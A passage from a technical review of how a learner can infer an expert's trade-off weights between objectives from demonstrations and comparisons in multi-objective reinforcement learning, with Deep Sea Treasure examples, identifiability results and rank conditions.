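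*Promptable Behaviors* provides evidence from real people. In it, a robot searches houses for an object while balancing five objectives, including speed and safety. Users gave demonstrations and answered questions for five scenarios, such as searching quietly at night. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights that human experts had written for each scenario. A score of 1 means the two sets of weights have identical proportions. For comparison, equal weights on all five objectives would score 0.45 for someone who cares about only one objective and 0.63 for someone who cares equally about two.

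| What the user provided | Similarity to the experts' weights |
|---|---|
| 1 demonstration | 0.71 |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.36 |
| 500 comparisons of single runs | 0.90 |
| 5 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.69 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.94 |

One demonstration was therefore much more useful than 50 single-run comparisons and about as useful as five group comparisons. The runs in a group all come from the same weights, which makes the difference between two groups easier to see. The benchmark is questionable because it consists of stated weights, which people find hard to get right. But other participants also judged whether the robot's behaviour suited each scenario, with 50% expected by chance. The robot's success rate was 65% after 25 group comparisons, 56% after one demonstration and 55% after 50 single-run comparisons. It was 60% when a language model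 chose the weights from a written instruction, with no demonstration or comparisons from the user.

### When nobody has measured the objectives

Cherukuri and Lala's estimate requires the return vector of each run, so only the weights are unknown. Comparisons can also help when the objectives have no reward signals, but they then have to provide much more information.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, have a teacher compare short stretches of behaviour under weights that the system supplies. In effect, the teacher answers questions such as "If speed counted for 0.4 and safety for 0.6, which of these would be better?" The system uses the answers to learn a reward for each objective and then trains one policy that works for any weights, but it does not learn anyone's own weights.

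The teacher in their experiments was a program that computed its answers from the true rewards. In each round of questions it compared 300 pairs under ten sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. On three standard tasks, including a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the resulting policies generally did about as well as policies trained on the true rewards. On an energy-storage task and a highway-driving task, the policies trained on learned rewards had higher average utility. Since the teacher had no information beyond the true rewards, this suggests that a learned reward can be easier to train on than the true one.

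A person would struggle to answer thousands of questions under numerical weights, because answering them takes the same skill as stating weights. One of Mu and colleagues' theorems suggests the easier approach of comparing policies on one objective at a time ("Which is safer?", "Which is faster?"). These comparisons are enough in principle to identify every Pareto-optimal policy, and the system could then ask about the trade-off between objectives.

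Drago and colleagues ask how much a learner could infer without telling the expert anything about weights or separating the objectives. The expert gives one of four answers about each pair of runs, and the probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the vector D lists how far the first run is ahead of the second on each objective, the scores are

- first better: half the sum of D
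- second better: minus half the sum of D
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of D) + β.

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the expert gives the last two answers. If one run is much better on speed but worse on safety by the same amount, D sums to zero and has a large standard deviation, so the expert is likely to answer "incomparable".

The model uses only the sum and the spread of the differences, so the learner cannot distinguish between sets of objectives that give the same sum and spread. With two objectives, this leaves little ambiguity. The learner may swap the labels and misjudge how strongly the objectives conflict, but any policy that is best for some weights on the learned objectives is also best for some weights on the true ones. With three objectives, there are infinitely many ways to rotate the objectives without changing any answer.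 Policies trained on nearly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal, but other policies may be only approximately Pareto-optimal. Drago and colleagues describe the guarantees as vacuous above three objectives, although the learner can still find the best policy for equal weights.

"Incomparable" answers also make the model harder to fit. The usual fitting methods can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, and the resulting error bound includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. Drago and colleagues can avoid the problem for two objectives but not yet for three. Questions are therefore far more useful when the objectives have been measured in advance, because a few answers can then reveal a trade-off that no number of answers about unmeasured objectives would.

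### The cost to the expert

Experts can provide demonstrations as part of their ordinary work, but answering questions takes extra time. The 25 group comparisons in *Promptable Behaviors* involve 100 robot runs, each up to 500 steps long. Zintgraf and colleagues worry that users will give up before the system has learned enough. This burden on users is a strong objection to learning everything from comparisons, but a weaker one to MORAL's approach, which uses questions only to settle what the demonstrations leave open. However, the figure of 25 questions comes from having a program answer them, so it doesn't account for human fatigue.

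People also contradict themselves. Zintgraf and colleagues let users rearrange their rankings, and their method keeps both conflicting answers because deleting them made no significant difference in experiments. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle. The logistic model treats errors as independent, so repeating a question should average them out. But an expert who always underestimates how long three more steps will take would give the same wrong answer every time, and the learner would become confident in the wrong weight. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that random answers only approximate human error.

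Some experts may be unable to choose. Drago and colleagues cite the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that it violates people's rationality to force them to make a decision they cannot make. A learner that forces a choice will get a usable answer, but that answer may not reflect a settled trade-off. Letting the expert say "incomparable" is more honest but gives the learner less information about the weights.

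The most serious objection concerns questions about situations the expert has never faced. The last question in the table offers seven units of treasure for 121 more steps, on a map where the longest direct trip takes 19. The expert has no experience of such trips and may be making up a trade-off on the spot, if people partly construct their preferences while answering. The learner can avoid this by waiting to ask until the weight matters. When the submarine reaches the map with the extra treasure, the learner can ask whether to go four steps further for one more unit. The expert can then look at the actual trip, and one answer is enough. But this works only if the expert is still available once the submarine is in use.

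## How many weights fit one demonstration

The number of questions a learner needs to ask depends on how many weights fit the demonstration. In the simplest case, the expert never makes a mistake, and the learner watches the expert in one environment for long enough to know the expert's return vector exactly. Any remaining uncertainty about the weights then comes from the problem itself.

### The cone of compatible weights

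If the expert is optimal, no other policy scores higher under the expert's weights. With V_E for the expert's return vector and V for another policy's,

w · (V_E − V) ≥ 0

must hold for every other policy. The learner knows the return vectors, so each policy that the expert could have followed gives one linear inequality on the weights. For the expert who fetches the treasure worth 92 in Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the trips to 86 and 112 set the familiar limits of 1/7 and 1/6 on the treasure weight w. The other seven direct trips set only looser limits, the closest being 0.125 from below and 0.172 from above.

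Multiplying both weights by the same positive number preserves every inequality, and so does adding another compatible set of weights. A set with these two properties is called a convex cone. On a plot of time weight against treasure weight, this expert's cone is a wedge about 1.9 degrees wide, between the directions (6, 1) and (5, 1), where the time weight is listed first. The wedge for the treasure worth 124 is 45 degrees wide. If the weights must sum to one, the compatible weights form an interval, or a polygon when there are three objectives.

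Cherukuri and Lala also aim to learn a cone of weight directions rather than a single vector. Under their definition, the learner succeeds if every direction in its estimated cone lies within a small angle of some direction in the true cone. A learner that returned just one compatible direction would succeed, so the definition does not require it to learn the true cone's width.

Listing every alternative policy is impractical. With four actions in each of 60 squares, the treasure grid has about 10³⁶ deterministic policies. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found a shorter description for a learner that knows what the expert would do in every state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as

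(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward for each state, P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, and P_a contains those for action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expert's expected total reward from each state. The condition therefore compares the expert's action with taking a different action once and then returning to the expert's policy. On the treasure grid, this gives at most 180 inequalities, which are linear in the weights if R is a weighted sum of known rewards.

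### Corner weights

An optimal policy usually fits a whole range of weights because the number of policies is finite. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses this fact to show that the number of corner weights is finite too. Each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight. For a treasure worth T at a distance of n steps, the score is (T + n)w − n. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the best available score at each weight as the maximum over all these lines,

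V*(w) = max over policies of w · V.

The graph of V* consists of straight segments that meet at corners, and the corner weights lie directly below these corners. The segment for the treasure worth 92 has a slope of 101, and the segments on either side have slopes of 94 and 125. A demonstration shows which segment the expert is on but not where along it. With three or more objectives, the segments become flat facets, and the corner weights are the points where the regions beneath the facets meet.

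Letting the expert choose at random does not round off the corners, because a mixture of policies scores the average of its parts and so never beats the best of them. But random choices can reveal more about the weights. An optimal expert who sometimes fetches 86 and sometimes 92 must value the two trips equally, which fixes the treasure weight at exactly 1/7. If the expert always broke the tie the same way, the demonstrations would not reveal this.

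A region of weights is narrow when its policy is only slightly better than a mixture of its neighbours. Mixing trips to the treasures worth 86 and 112 gives an average of 91.2 units in nine steps, only 0.8 less than the treasure worth 92. If that treasure were worth exactly 91.2, it would be optimal only at a weight of about 0.161, where it would tie with both neighbours. Narrow regions are easy to miss, but on this map missing one may make little difference to utility. An expert who could not fetch 92 would lose at most 0.13 in utility by taking the better of its two neighbours.

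Coarse searches over the weights miss some treasures. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*) and Shah and Jeewa (*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, 2025) trained agents at 11 weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They used the original treasure values, but on the convex map the same weights would never produce a trip to the treasures worth 34, 58, 86 or 92.

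Searching at the corner weights avoids this. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses such a search, called optimistic linear support, to build a set of policies for running an electricity grid.

1. Train at weights of 0 and 1, which gives the trips to the treasures worth 1 and 124.
2. Find the weight at which these two trips tie, 0.128, and train there. The result is the trip to 86.
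3. Find where the new trip ties with each of the old ones, at 0.076 and 0.224, and train there. This gives the trips to 34 and 116.
4. Continue until training at a tie no longer produces anything better.

The search needs 19 training runs, ten to find the trips and nine to confirm the corner weights between them. It relies on each run finding the best policy. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that deep Q-learning, a common way to train neural networks for such tasks, has no bound on how far its policies fall short of the best one.

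Missing alternatives make the range of compatible weights look wider than it is. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assigns weights to demonstrations by computing corner weights among the demonstrations only. This suits its purpose of choosing weights for training, but it could give a loose estimate of what an expert wants. If the only demonstrations were trips to 34, 92 and 124, the range for the expert who fetched 92 would run from 0.094 to 0.238, six times as wide as the true range.

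### Smooth and straight fronts

The range shrinks to a point if the expert can adjust the trade-off continuously. Suppose the sea floor holds a seam of ore instead of separate treasures, and a submarine that travels n steps along it collects 30√n units, where n need not be a whole number. After nine steps it has 90 units and is gaining five more per step. The expert stops when the next bit of ore is no longer worth the time, which happens when

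w × 15/√n = 1 − w, or w = √n / (√n + 15).

An expert who stops after nine steps must have a treasure weight of 1/6, and one who stops after 16 must have a weight of 0.21. The Pareto-optimal returns form a smooth curve that bulges outward, and the weight vector must be perpendicular to the curve at the expert's return. A smooth curve has only one perpendicular direction at each point, so only one weight fits, whereas a corner would allow many. Many weights also fit at the ends of the curve. If the seam runs out after 25 steps, an expert who continues to the end could have any treasure weight of 0.25 or more.

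Finite problems can come close to this. If the submarine can stop only at whole steps, stopping at nine leaves a range of weights 0.008 wide, but the range shrinks to 0.0008 if it can stop at every tenth of a step. An expert who chooses among many closely spaced options therefore reveals much more about their weights than one who chooses among ten treasures.

A demonstration between the ends of a straight front also identifies the weights, but they are of little use for prediction. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, describe a grid called the Pyramid where the Pareto-optimal returns lie along a straight line, with each gain on one objective matched by an equal loss on the other. An expert who picks a point between the ends must weight the objectives equally, since any other weights would make one of the ends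 the best choice. But with equal weights every point on the line is equally good, so a learner cannot use the weights to predict which point the expert will pick.

### Objectives that rise and fall together

Even a smooth front does not help when two objectives always change in step. Suppose that V₂ = aV₁ + b for every policy. Then

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = (w₁ + aw₂)V₁ + bw₂.

The last term is the same for all policies, so behaviour depends only on the combined weight w₁ + aw₂. Suppose the submarine burns two units of fuel per step and saving fuel is a third objective. An expert who fetches the treasure worth 92 could have weights of 0.85 on time, 0 on fuel and 0.15 on treasure. Weights of 0 on time, 0.73 on fuel and 0.27 on treasure fit just as well. No trip on this map could show whether the expert is in a hurry or saving fuel.

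Stepping onto the road and colliding with a car are linked in a similar way in Lu and colleagues' Traffic environment. Before rescaling, the expert who is always safe has a weight of 10 on each road step and 50 on each collision. If every road step carried a one-in-five risk of collision, this expert would lose an average of 20 per road step. Experts with weights of 20 and 0, or 0 and 100, would lose the same amount, so all three would behave identically. The risk actually varies because the cars move. An expert who minds only collisions can wait for a gap and cross, while one who objects to using the road goes around. A learner can use those crossings to separate the two weights.

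Van Moffaert and Nowé observe that engineers often do not know in advance which objectives are correlated. A designer can check by computing return vectors for a varied set of policies and examining the differences between them. With d objectives, these differences must point in d independent directions, or some weights can't be told apart. Weights can also be hard to separate when the directions are nearly dependent, as with the Shanghai drivers' speed and fuel use.

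### Behaviour that fits no weights

The inequalities can also contradict one another, so that no weights satisfy them all. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, an expert takes 14 steps to fetch the treasure worth 50. Preferring this to the nearest treasure requires a weight on treasure of at least 13/62, or 0.210. Preferring it to the furthest requires a weight of at most 5/79, or 0.063. No weight meets both bounds, and the same is true for the other seven treasures between the nearest and the furthest.

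| Treasure (original values) | Steps | Lowest weight at which it beats the nearest | Highest weight at which it beats the furthest | Average treasure from mixing nearest and furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.116 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.667 | 0.104 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.600 | 0.092 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.087 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.348 | 0.085 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | 0.343 | 0.057 | 83.0 |
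| 50 | 14 | 0.210 | 0.063 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | 0.180 | 0.038 | 110.3 |

The last column explains the contradiction. A submarine that goes to the furthest treasure on 72% of its trips and the nearest on the rest averages 14 steps, like the expert, but brings back an average of 89.8 units instead of 50. An expert who cared only about a weighted sum of averages would prefer that mixture whatever the weights. On a plot of the returns, the eight middle treasures lie below the straight line joining the two ends, so the front is called concave. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that this is a fundamental limit of scalarisation, and they recommended learning a set of policies instead.

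Van Moffaert and colleagues found the same two extreme trips with a weighted sum as Mannion and colleagues. But Van Moffaert's agents switched between the trips at a treasure weight between 0.3 and 0.4, well above the 0.128 that applies without discounting. They used a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces the value of the furthest treasure from 124 units to about 19 and moves the corner weight to about 0.30. A learner that uses discounted returns therefore needs to know the expert's discount factor before it can infer weights.

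Narrow regions are also a problem for other scoring rules. Van Moffaert and colleagues tried the Chebyshev function, which multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best known value by a weight and scores an outcome by the largest product, where smaller is better. With it they found eight of the ten trips. The treasure worth 24 turned up in only 0.001% of cases. They attribute this to the treasure worth 50 being just one move further on, which made increments of 0.1 between weights too coarse.

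An empty set of weights is a useful warning, but some methods cannot give it. A network trained to predict weights from returns will still output a weight for the expert who fetches 50, and an agent trained with that weight will fetch either 1 or 124. A learner that checks the inequalities can detect that no weights fit. It can also check whether any single trip beats the expert's on every objective. One does for the expert who takes nine steps to fetch 78 on the convex map, so that expert probably made a mistake. No single trip does for the expert who fetches 50 on the original map, which suggests that the weighted sum is the wrong model.

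### What known objectives remove from the general problem

Inverse reinforcement learning without a list of objectives has further ambiguities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell (1998) with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Amin and Singh give three causes. First, a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Second, rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount in every state, never changes behaviour, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, two rewards may have the same optimal policy in the environment where the learner watched the expert but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They consider only the third ambiguity worth resolving, because the others concern only how the reward is written down.

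The result about adding a constant assumes that the task never ends. It would fail in the treasure environment, because an extra reward for every step would cancel the time penalty and the expert would travel further out. When the objectives are known, the learner cannot add such a constant anyway, because it can adjust only the weights.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward to

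R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The terms added by potential shaping cancel along a run, apart from one that depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. A general learner therefore could not determine whether the expert enjoys moving right and dislikes moving left by the same amount, provided the final reward made up the difference. Changing the weights cannot reproduce potential shaping on the treasure map. Raising the treasure weight by δ and lowering the time weight by δ adds δ to the reward for each ordinary move. Moving right and then left would add 2δ, but potential shaping adds nothing over a round trip, so δ must be zero.

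*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* adds another change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. In the Traffic example, a guaranteed penalty of 20 for each road step has the same average as a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 100. Knowing the objectives does not remove this ambiguity if the designers have listed both penalties.

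| Ambiguity in the general problem | When the objectives are known |
|---|---|
| Zero reward everywhere | Gone, because the weights sum to one |
| Rescaling the whole reward | Gone, once the units are fixed |
| Adding a constant to every reward | Gone, unless an objective is itself constant |
| Potential shaping | Gone, unless a listed objective is itself a shaping term |
| Moving reward between chance outcomes | Remains for objectives that are linked on average |
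| Different rewards with the same optimal policy | Remains as the cone of compatible weights |

A learner that needs a single answer must use some rule to choose one from the cone. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Applied to whole trips, this rule gives a treasure weight of 0.161 for the expert who fetches 92, close to the interval's midpoint of 0.155. For the expert who fetches 124, it gives 1, which leaves no weight on time, while the midpoint is 0.75. The demonstration supports both answers equally, so the difference comes entirely from the rule.

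Knowing the objectives also limits the ambiguity on a new map. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, a general reward learned in one environment may be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different effects. With known objectives, the cone of weights that fit the demonstration does not widen as long as the expert's weights stay the same, but the best choice on a new map may depend on where in the cone those weights lie.

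## What can narrow the weights to one answer

An expert's occasional mistakes help narrow the weights, because their frequency shows how strongly the expert prefers the better option. If the expert always makes the same trip, the learner gets nothing new after the first run. An expert who fetches the treasure worth 124 in 99 of 100 runs, and the one worth 122 in the other, probably values the extra treasure more than an expert who splits the runs 60 to 40.

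### What slips reveal

The noisy-expert model turns this idea into a calculation. Going on from 122 to 124 takes two more steps for two more units, so an expert with treasure weight w gains 2w − 2(1 − w), or 4w − 2. The model then predicts

(runs to 124) / (runs to 122) = exp(β(4w − 2)).

The precision β measures how reliably the expert chooses the best option. At zero the expert chooses at random, and at high values the expert almost never makes a mistake. Suppose the expert takes 124 in 80% of runs and 122 in the rest. This four-to-one ratio gives w = 0.5 + (ln 4)/(4β), so the inferred weight depends on β.

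| Precision β | Treasure weight w | How often the expert would choose 125 over 124 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.4% |

The same 80% can come from a careless expert with a strong preference or a careful expert with a weak one, and more runs would not show which. With β = 1, random variation leaves an error of about 0.06 in the estimated weight after 100 runs, whereas a wrong guess about β could shift the estimate by 0.26.

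A second pair of options does settle it. The last column of the table refers to the map with an extra treasure worth 125, four steps beyond the one worth 124. The three experts behave identically when choosing between 122 and 124 but very differently here. In general, the logarithm of the ratio for any two trips is

βw × (extra treasure) − β(1 − w) × (extra steps).

This equation has two unknowns, βw and β(1 − w), which sum to β, so two pairs are enough to find both. The pairs must offer treasure at different rates per step. If one pair offers two units for two steps and the other offers four units for four steps, they give the same equation. The original map contains a suitable second pair, 116 and 122, but these experts would fetch 116 only about once in 500, 2,300 and 46,000 runs, respectively.

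The weights can be separated from the precision, β, only because they sum to one. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes that rescaling a general reward has the same effect on behaviour as changing the noise. Doubling every reward and halving β would leave every choice probability unchanged.

By the formula above, a learner that already knows β can estimate the weight most precisely from a given number of runs when the expert takes the worse option about 8% of the time. A more careful expert slips too rarely for the learner to measure the slip rate well, and a more careless expert's choices barely depend on the weight.

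With many possible trips, the learner fits all the frequencies at once, usually by adjusting the weights until the model's average returns match the expert's, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did. This identifies the weights because any small change in them changes a noisy expert's average returns, whereas a perfect expert's may not change. If the model describes whole trips, only one pair of values for βw and β(1 − w) gives a match, unless some weighted sum of the objectives is the same on every trip.

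### Rewards that explain the same noisy behaviour

In a longer task the expert may slip at any step, and each choice also affects what the expert can do later. Cao and colleagues analyse an expert who maximises total reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. The size of the bonus is λ, which plays the role of 1/β. Such an expert takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ),

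where V(s) is the total the expert can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if the expert starts with action a. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with v in place of V because the learner doesn't know the values. It can estimate π by counting actions, but nothing in the counts reveals v. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v will do. Each choice of v gives a reward that explains the expert's behaviour exactly.

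A general reward on the treasure grid has 240 unknown numbers. The four probabilities in each square sum to one, so the learner observes only three independent numbers per square, or 180 in all. That leaves 60 free numbers, the values of v.

More data cannot reduce this freedom, which is the potential shaping of general IRL. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions. A learner can still choose one reward by convention, such as the normalisation in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), but the convention does not identify which of the equivalent rewards the expert has.

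Knowing the objectives can remove the freedom entirely. If the reward is w₁r₁ + … + w_dr_d, two sets of weights produce the same behaviour only if the difference between their rewards has the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. So if λ is known, the weights are unique exactly when no non-zero mix of the objectives,

c₁r₁(s, a) + … + c_dr_d(s, a),

has that form for any v. The coefficients of the mix may be negative. This assumes an expert who gives every objective some weight. If the weights must also sum to one, the designer only needs to check mixes whose coefficients sum to zero. A set of objectives that passes the full test lets the learner work out λ as well, just as the second pair of treasures did. The test involves only the objectives and the environment, so designers can run it before they record a single demonstration.

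A constant time penalty fails the test in a task that never ends. If every step has a reward of −1, setting v to −1/(1 − γ) in every state makes v(s) − γE[v(s′)] equal −1. For example, with γ = 0.9, v is −10 everywhere, and −10 − 0.9 × (−10) = −1. The expert receives the same penalty whatever they do, so the penalty's weight cannot affect their behaviour.

Suppose the submarine incurred the time penalty forever, even after delivering its treasure. The learner could then measure the treasure weight relative to the noise, but not the time weight. It could still get a time weight by subtracting the treasure weight from one, but the result would depend on the assumed λ. Halving λ would halve the inferred treasure weight and add the difference to the time weight.

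In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the run ends at the treasure. The penalty passes the test in this environment because, unlike potential shaping, it does not cancel out over a round trip.

### A second environment

Watching the expert somewhere else can also remove the freedom in v. Each environment leaves its own family of changes to the reward that would not affect behaviour there. A wrong reward can fit the expert in both environments only if its difference from the true one belongs to both families, so that

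v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s′)]

for every state and action, where v and u are the free functions in the two environments. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces v or u to be constant. Noisy experts with the same reward in two such environments then identify it up to an added constant.

Two maps the size of the treasure grid give 240 equations in 120 unknowns, so the condition often holds. The environments may differ in where actions lead or only in how heavily the experts discount the future. Amin and Singh had earlier shown that demonstrations from perfect experts in several well-chosen environments also determine the reward, but only up to scale and an added constant. If the experts' choices are noisy and the size of the noise is known, the scale can be determined too.

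Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as a rank test that a computer can run. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. For each action, they place I − γ₁T¹_a beside I − γ₂T²_a. They then stack these blocks into one matrix and compute its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The matrix has 2n columns, and the rank is one lower because the constant cannot be determined.

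In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. Rolland and colleagues also recovered a reward on a grid of 100 squares from two experts whose moves were random 40% and 20% of the time. They did the same with two experts on that grid who differed only in their discount factors.

Environments that are nearly alike may satisfy the rank condition and still be of little use. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated behaviour then become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for a learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities. If each table is accurate to within ε and there are k actions, the second-smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how close the rank is to dropping, must exceed

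ε√(2k) × max(γ₁, γ₂).

With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, that is about 2.5 times the error in the tables. The learner also has to estimate the expert's policy, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in that estimate carry over to the reward.

### Two environments with known objectives

A second environment is more useful when the objectives are known. The time and fuel weights could not be separated for the submarine that burns two units of fuel per step. Suppose the same expert also pilots one that burns three. Demonstrations in the first submarine give the time weight plus twice the fuel weight, relative to the treasure weight, and those in the second give the time weight plus three times the fuel weight, also relative to the treasure weight. If the expert's slips show that saving a step is worth 3.33 units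 of treasure in the first and 4.33 in the second, the weights must be 0.4 on time, 0.3 on fuel and 0.3 on treasure.

For the general case, Rolland and colleagues prove a version of their rank condition for d known features, which correspond to the objectives, by adding columns for the features to the matrix. The weights are exactly identifiable if the rank is 2n + d. If some linear combination of the features is constant everywhere, the rank can be at most 2n + d − 1, and if it reaches that value, the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

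Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with an economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, giving 400 states. Two firms face random productivity shocks of different sizes. Without known features, the rank is 552, below the 799 needed. The true reward is a weighted sum of output, the capital left after depreciation, and new investment, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Adding these three features raises the rank to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and they recover the reward exactly.

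This example is probably more fragile than the rank suggests. If v(s) is the firm's capital, then v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is a weighted sum of the second and third features, because next year's capital is what remains after depreciation plus new investment. If capital loses 10% of its value each year and γ is 0.9, weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 produce the same behaviour as 1, 1 and −1, however large the productivity shocks. The learner therefore cannot determine which set is right from two firms that differ only in their shocks.

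The full rank presumably arises because the computer model rounds capital to 20 levels, which slightly breaks this relationship. Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations. Two firms with different discount factors would separate the weights even without rounding.

### Deadlines

A deadline can provide the same kind of information as a second environment, because an expert with ten moves left faces a different problem from one with two moves left, even if the reward is the same. Cao and colleagues consider tasks without randomness in which the expert can stay put at the start and can reach every state within m moves. They prove that the learner can identify a fixed reward up to a constant by observing how the expert's choices change over at least m + 1 moves, provided that any reward given at the end is known.

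On the treasure grid, the submarine stays put when it bumps into a wall, and the furthest square is 19 moves away. A deadline of 20 moves would be enough if the submarine waited at its treasure until then. However, the learner would need many runs to estimate the choice probabilities in every square at every stage.

This works only if the reward stays the same throughout. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies tasks in which the reward may change from step to step, so v can change too. From the rewards that fit, it selects the one with the fewest changes or the fewest features. These rules are reasonable when real priorities rarely change, but the narrowing then comes from the rule rather than the expert's behaviour.

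### What no number of experts can reveal

Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many experts the learner watches. Suppose a reservoir operator's reward includes a bonus for every rainy day. The operator cannot affect the rain, so the bonus changes no decision. In the formula, let v(s) be the expected discounted total of the bonus from today onward, given today's weather. Then v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is today's bonus. The same is true in every climate, with a different v for each, so watching operators in other climates does not reveal the bonus.

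Rolland and colleagues prove that a general reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. Weather, customer demand and stock prices are typical examples. The result limits general rewards more than it limits weights. If each listed objective depends on what the expert does, as flood damage and irrigation do, the learner may still be able to infer all the weights. The learner could not infer the weight of an objective that measured only rainfall, but that weight would not affect the behavior of a system trained on the inferred reward unless the system could influence rainfall.

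A learner can also act well in a new environment without fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that if watching an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward, any reward that fits the earlier experts will produce an optimal policy there. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, where the experts faced different wind patterns. Each of the first four experts narrowed the set of possible rewards, and later ones did not. The reward was still not identifiable, but training on the recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a new wind pattern. In the investment model, the rank of 552 was also enough to predict the behavior of a firm facing much larger shocks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer without full identification.

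### Several imperfect demonstrators

All of these results for noisy experts rely on knowing how the expert makes mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make the weaker assumption that each demonstrator has a declared error level ε, an upper limit on how far their performance falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward under which each demonstrator stays within their limit. This requires no model of when or why demonstrators make mistakes, but it usually leaves a range of answers instead of one.

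With known objectives, the rule is that a demonstrator's utility loss under the weights w must not exceed ε:

(best possible w·V) − w·V_E ≤ ε.

Setting ε to zero gives the cone for a perfect expert. Suppose two people both have a treasure weight of 0.13, which makes the treasure worth 86 the best choice for each. The first instead takes 9 steps to fetch a treasure worth 78, and the second takes 11 steps to fetch one worth 92. Neither trip is optimal under any weights. But if each person has a declared error of 2, the first trip allows treasure weights from 0.083 to 0.143, and the second allows weights from 0.111 to 0.182. Only weights from 0.111 to 0.143 satisfy both, and these are exactly the weights at which 86 is the best treasure, so the learner can identify the best trip even though neither person made it.

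Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, because each one adds a constraint. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set becomes strictly smaller exactly when some reward still in it would give the new demonstrator a loss above their declared level. The first person's trip allows a weight of 0.083, but the second person's loss at that weight would be 2.67, so the second trip rules it out.

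They also give a simpler condition: narrowing is guaranteed if the declared error is less than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on actions nobody has yet tried, divided by the number of state–action pairs already seen. If the earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time elsewhere, any declared error below 0.002 is enough. This threshold looks tiny because the rewards in their theory must sum to one over all state–action pairs, so the average reward is also very small.

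### How close the remaining rewards come

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues measure success by the gap, the largest loss of the truly optimal policy under any remaining reward. A gap of zero means that this policy is optimal under every remaining reward. They prove two bounds, both assuming that the declared levels do not rule out the true reward.

The first bound suits demonstrators who are nearly optimal. Let d list how often each action occurs in each state, with later steps discounted, for any mixture of the demonstrators. Let d* be the same list for the optimal policy, and ε the average declared error of the mixture. The gap is at most

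‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

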